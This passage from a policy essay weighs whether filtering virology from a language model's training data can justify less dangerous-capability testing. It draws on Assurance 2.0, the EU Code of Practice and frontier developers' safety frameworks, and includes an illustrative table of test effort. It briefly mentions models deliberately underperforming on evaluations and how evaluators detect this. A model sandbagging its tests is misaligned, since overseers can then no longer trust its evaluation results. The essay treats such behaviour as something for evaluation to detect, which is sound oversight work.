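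Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using the final probabilities only to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. The worked model is useful for this even if nobody believes its inputs. If there is a 10% chance that the tests are blind, more trials can't bring confidence to 99% unless t is at least 91%. If there is a 5% chance of a gap in a shared list, confidence can't reach 99% whatever t is, so the developer should get a second list before running more trials.

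A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of engineers who are 90% confident that a system meets a strict standard. With some further assumptions, they might be 99% confident that it meets a laxer one. Likewise, a developer that can't justify 99% confidence that its model lacks all dangerous knowledge of virology might be able to justify 99% confidence that the model helps a novice little more than a search engine does.

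## May a developer test less?

Good design evidence can reduce the number of failed trials a developer needs for a given level of confidence, from 458 to 239 in the earlier example. But trials are only one part of testing a model, and a claim about how the developer built it needs tests of its own. Whether the developer does less work overall depends on how much work those tests add, and on what its regulator and its own policies let it skip.

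### Three positions

One possible view is that design evidence can replace some tests. Nobody needs to test whether GPT-2 can process audio, because it has no input for sound. Strigini and Povyakalo's calculations for software show how much testing developers could skip if they had a strong reason to expect success. Testing also takes up specialists' time, and they might find more by examining an unfiltered model. No one appears to have published this argument for a filtered language model.

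A more cautious view is that design evidence only adds a second argument, and the developer should still run every test it would have run without it. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this view when it recommends against relying on filtering alone. Britain's nuclear regulator requires independent checks of finished software however good the production record is. The best reason for the cautious view is that a developer can use extra evidence to become more confident or to run fewer tests, but the same evidence can't fully do both. Google DeepMind's reviewers found only weak support for its claim about Gemini's abilities in deployment, so extra evidence was needed to raise confidence in that claim rather than to reduce testing.

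A design claim could also increase the total burden, because the developer has to prove that the design worked. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, supports this view. The more a signatory's decision to release a model depends on a safety mitigation, the more thoroughly it has to test that mitigation, including against fine-tuning attacks. The Code lists filtering training data as a mitigation, so a developer that relies on filtering alone has to test it most thoroughly. NIH likewise required extra tests of weakened bacteria before it let researchers use less physical containment.

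A developer could need fewer trials and more kinds of test at the same time, so these views conflict less than they appear to.

### Which tests could shrink?

The number of trials is the easiest part of testing to reduce, but the saving can disappear if the model's success rate is lower than assumed. If the filter let a little knowledge through and the model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts instead of 1%, evaluators need 479 consecutive failures instead of 239. That is slightly more than the 458 they needed with weaker design evidence. A model that succeeds half as often is also less dangerous, though attackers can keep trying. To justify fewer trials, the developer needs experiments with similar filters that support both its starting confidence and the success rate it assumes.

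The range of subjects tested is much harder to cut. Developers that sign the European Commission's Code have to consider four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A virology filter affects only part of the first. Evaluators could test fewer topics within virology if specialists showed that every route to the harm requires the same step, and that the model doesn't know that step. Otherwise they should test widely, because the material the filter missed may be concentrated in one topic.

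Design evidence is rarely a reason to try less hard to elicit a capability. The Code requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and filtering the training data does not make those people less skilled. An exception is the effort spent detecting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI can respond to a model that underperforms on purpose by using a method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's score. Evaluators could spend less time looking for deliberate underperformance if records of every training stage show that the model never encountered virology.

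Design evidence could reduce retesting most after small updates. If nobody understands why a model failed its tests, almost any update might make it succeed. But if it failed because it never learned virology, an update that adds no virology and no new tools probably won't change that. To rely on this reasoning, the developer needs a complete log of changes, including any data that other models generated. Design evidence doesn't reduce the retesting needed after a new pretraining run.

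### Tests that a design claim adds

A developer that relies on its filter has to add or expand four kinds of test:

- Hostile fine-tuning. An ordinary inability argument already includes enough fine-tuning to bring out what a model knows. For a design claim, an outside team also has to try to teach the model what it lacks, within a stated budget.
- Supplied documents and search. Evaluators compare people who have the model and the missing papers or a search tool with people who have the same material but no model.
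- Comparison with an unfiltered twin, or pairs of smaller models. If the unfiltered model fails the same tests, the filter doesn't explain the result, and the developer loses its reason for lighter retesting.
- Adjacent skills. For a virology filter, these include cell biology, protein design and solving problems in laboratory work. A large improvement in any of them could undermine the claim.

The developer can avoid most of this work by filtering its data without relying on the filter in its safety case. It would still get whatever protection the filter provides, but the filter would not count as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

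### What current rules allow

None of the main rules lets a developer test less just because of how it built the model. Most of the reductions they allow depend on comparing the model with one the developer has already assessed.

The European Commission's Code has the most explicit version. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model will usually have gone through a full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions:

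1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as in architecture, tools or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

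A developer with a similarly safe or safer model still has to run its own state-of-the-art evaluations, though it can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. For most evaluations, the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum, with no shorter period for filtered models. The developer doesn't have to appoint independent evaluators, give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models.

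A filter could help a model qualify as similarly safe, because the comparison applies to one risk at a time. A model that is much better at programming than its reference model could still qualify for weapons. But the Code groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk, so a lower score in virology doesn't make up for a higher one in chemistry. Lightweight benchmarks may also understate a filtered model's capabilities if they don't test it with a search tool. The third condition should prevent this error, but only if the developer considers the model's tools.

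The Code covers filtering only briefly. Its example is removing data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Removing hazardous knowledge is a different purpose, although the Code's introductory principles encourage methods that reduce biological risks while preserving useful biomedical abilities.

Another principle comes closer to letting developers test less because of a model's design. Under it, developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one has "conclusively ruled out" the risk. A developer could cite this exception for GPT-2's inability to process audio, but hardly for a language model trained on filtered data that can still read a virology paper. These principles guide how people interpret the Code, but they aren't among its commitments.

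Filtering doesn't exempt a model from the rules either. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), whatever the training data contained. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of this part of the Code, the experts who led the drafting ask for a quick way for developers to contest the presumption and suggest considering thresholds based on capabilities. Even under such thresholds, a model that matched the best models in every field except virology would probably still be covered.

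Anthropic's approach is also comparative. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each release. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it reasoned that Claude Opus 4.7 did not advance the company's capability frontier. The company can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

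The policy doesn't specify whether "more capable" means in general or in a dangerous field. If it means in general, a much stronger model would need a new analysis even if Anthropic had filtered all the relevant biology out of its training data. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic accepts that an early argument against the risk of sabotage by misaligned models can be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations" while that risk is merely plausible. This allows inability arguments, but gives a developer no additional relief for having designed the limitation.

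OpenAI's wording leaves more room for design evidence. Its 2025 framework covers deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address, so OpenAI could argue that a model has no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in biology if biology was filtered out of its training data. However, the framework lists every frontier model OpenAI plans to release as an example of a covered deployment, and OpenAI runs the full set of automated tests on every covered model. Design evidence is more likely to matter afterwards, when OpenAI's internal safety group considers all the evidence and decides whether to ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work or expert red-teaming.

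OpenAI also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that it found to be below High, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. For a filtered model, this is reasonable only if the developer knows what was in the data used to make the new version, because a small amount of virology data could matter more than a large amount of other data.

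Weak design evidence is unlikely to save OpenAI any work. According to its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The rules may also change soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

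Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, described earlier, allow it to test less based on a test score and a forecast of progress. A filter might help keep the score low, but it could also make the forecast less reliable, because one change to the data or tools could suddenly restore the ability.

### Two test plans

Suppose a developer has two models of equal general ability, and filtered virology from the training data of only one. It sells both as chatbots with a search tool and a fine-tuning service, and keeps the weights private. Both have failed the virology tests so far, so the developer could still make an inability argument for either.

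The table gives invented amounts of work in person-days. Each long task takes a quarter of a day to run and mark. The numbers of trials come from the earlier calculation for 99% confidence, with starting confidence of 50% for the unfiltered model and 90% for the filtered one. That calculation leaves out the chance that the tests would miss the capability altogether.

| Item | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
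|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5 | 10, with more on the topics the filter handled worst |
| Long virology tasks | 115, for 458 trials | 60, for 239 trials |
| Other dangerous subjects | 200 | 200 |
| Prompting and checks for deliberate underperformance | 30 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 10, to bring out what the model knows | 40, to try to teach it what it lacks |
| Search and supplied documents | 15, with the search tool only | 40, with added papers and a group that has no model |
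| Adjacent skills | 10 | 20 |
| Comparison with unfiltered models | 0 | 30, for pairs of small models |
| Audit of the filter and its records | 0 | 30 |
| **Total before release** | **385** | **450** |
| Each minor update | 40 | 15 |

The filter saves 65 days of testing but adds 130, so the filtered model takes 65 more days to assess before release. It then saves 25 days on every minor update, so it takes less time overall from the third update. A developer that replaces its models every few months might not reach a third update. It could reuse the experiments on small models for the next generation, but that would save only 30 days, and the filtered model would still take longer to assess before release.

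These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the filtered model would succeed on only 0.5% of attempts, the extra trials add 60 days, and the filtered model saves time overall only from the sixth update. The saving on updates also depends on the developer testing the unfiltered model more thoroughly each time. Current rules don't require that difference, so the developer might retest both models equally lightly.

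If the unfiltered model succeeds at the long tasks, it has the capability, and the developer can stop testing for inability. But the developer then has to build and test refusals, monitoring and stronger security. In that case, filtering might save far more by making some of these safeguards unnecessary than by shortening the tests.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, tests of the filtered model need a larger retraining budget, and one test needs to combine fine-tuning with supplied documents. The developer would also save much less testing on updates, because it would have to keep reassessing the old copies as retraining methods improved.
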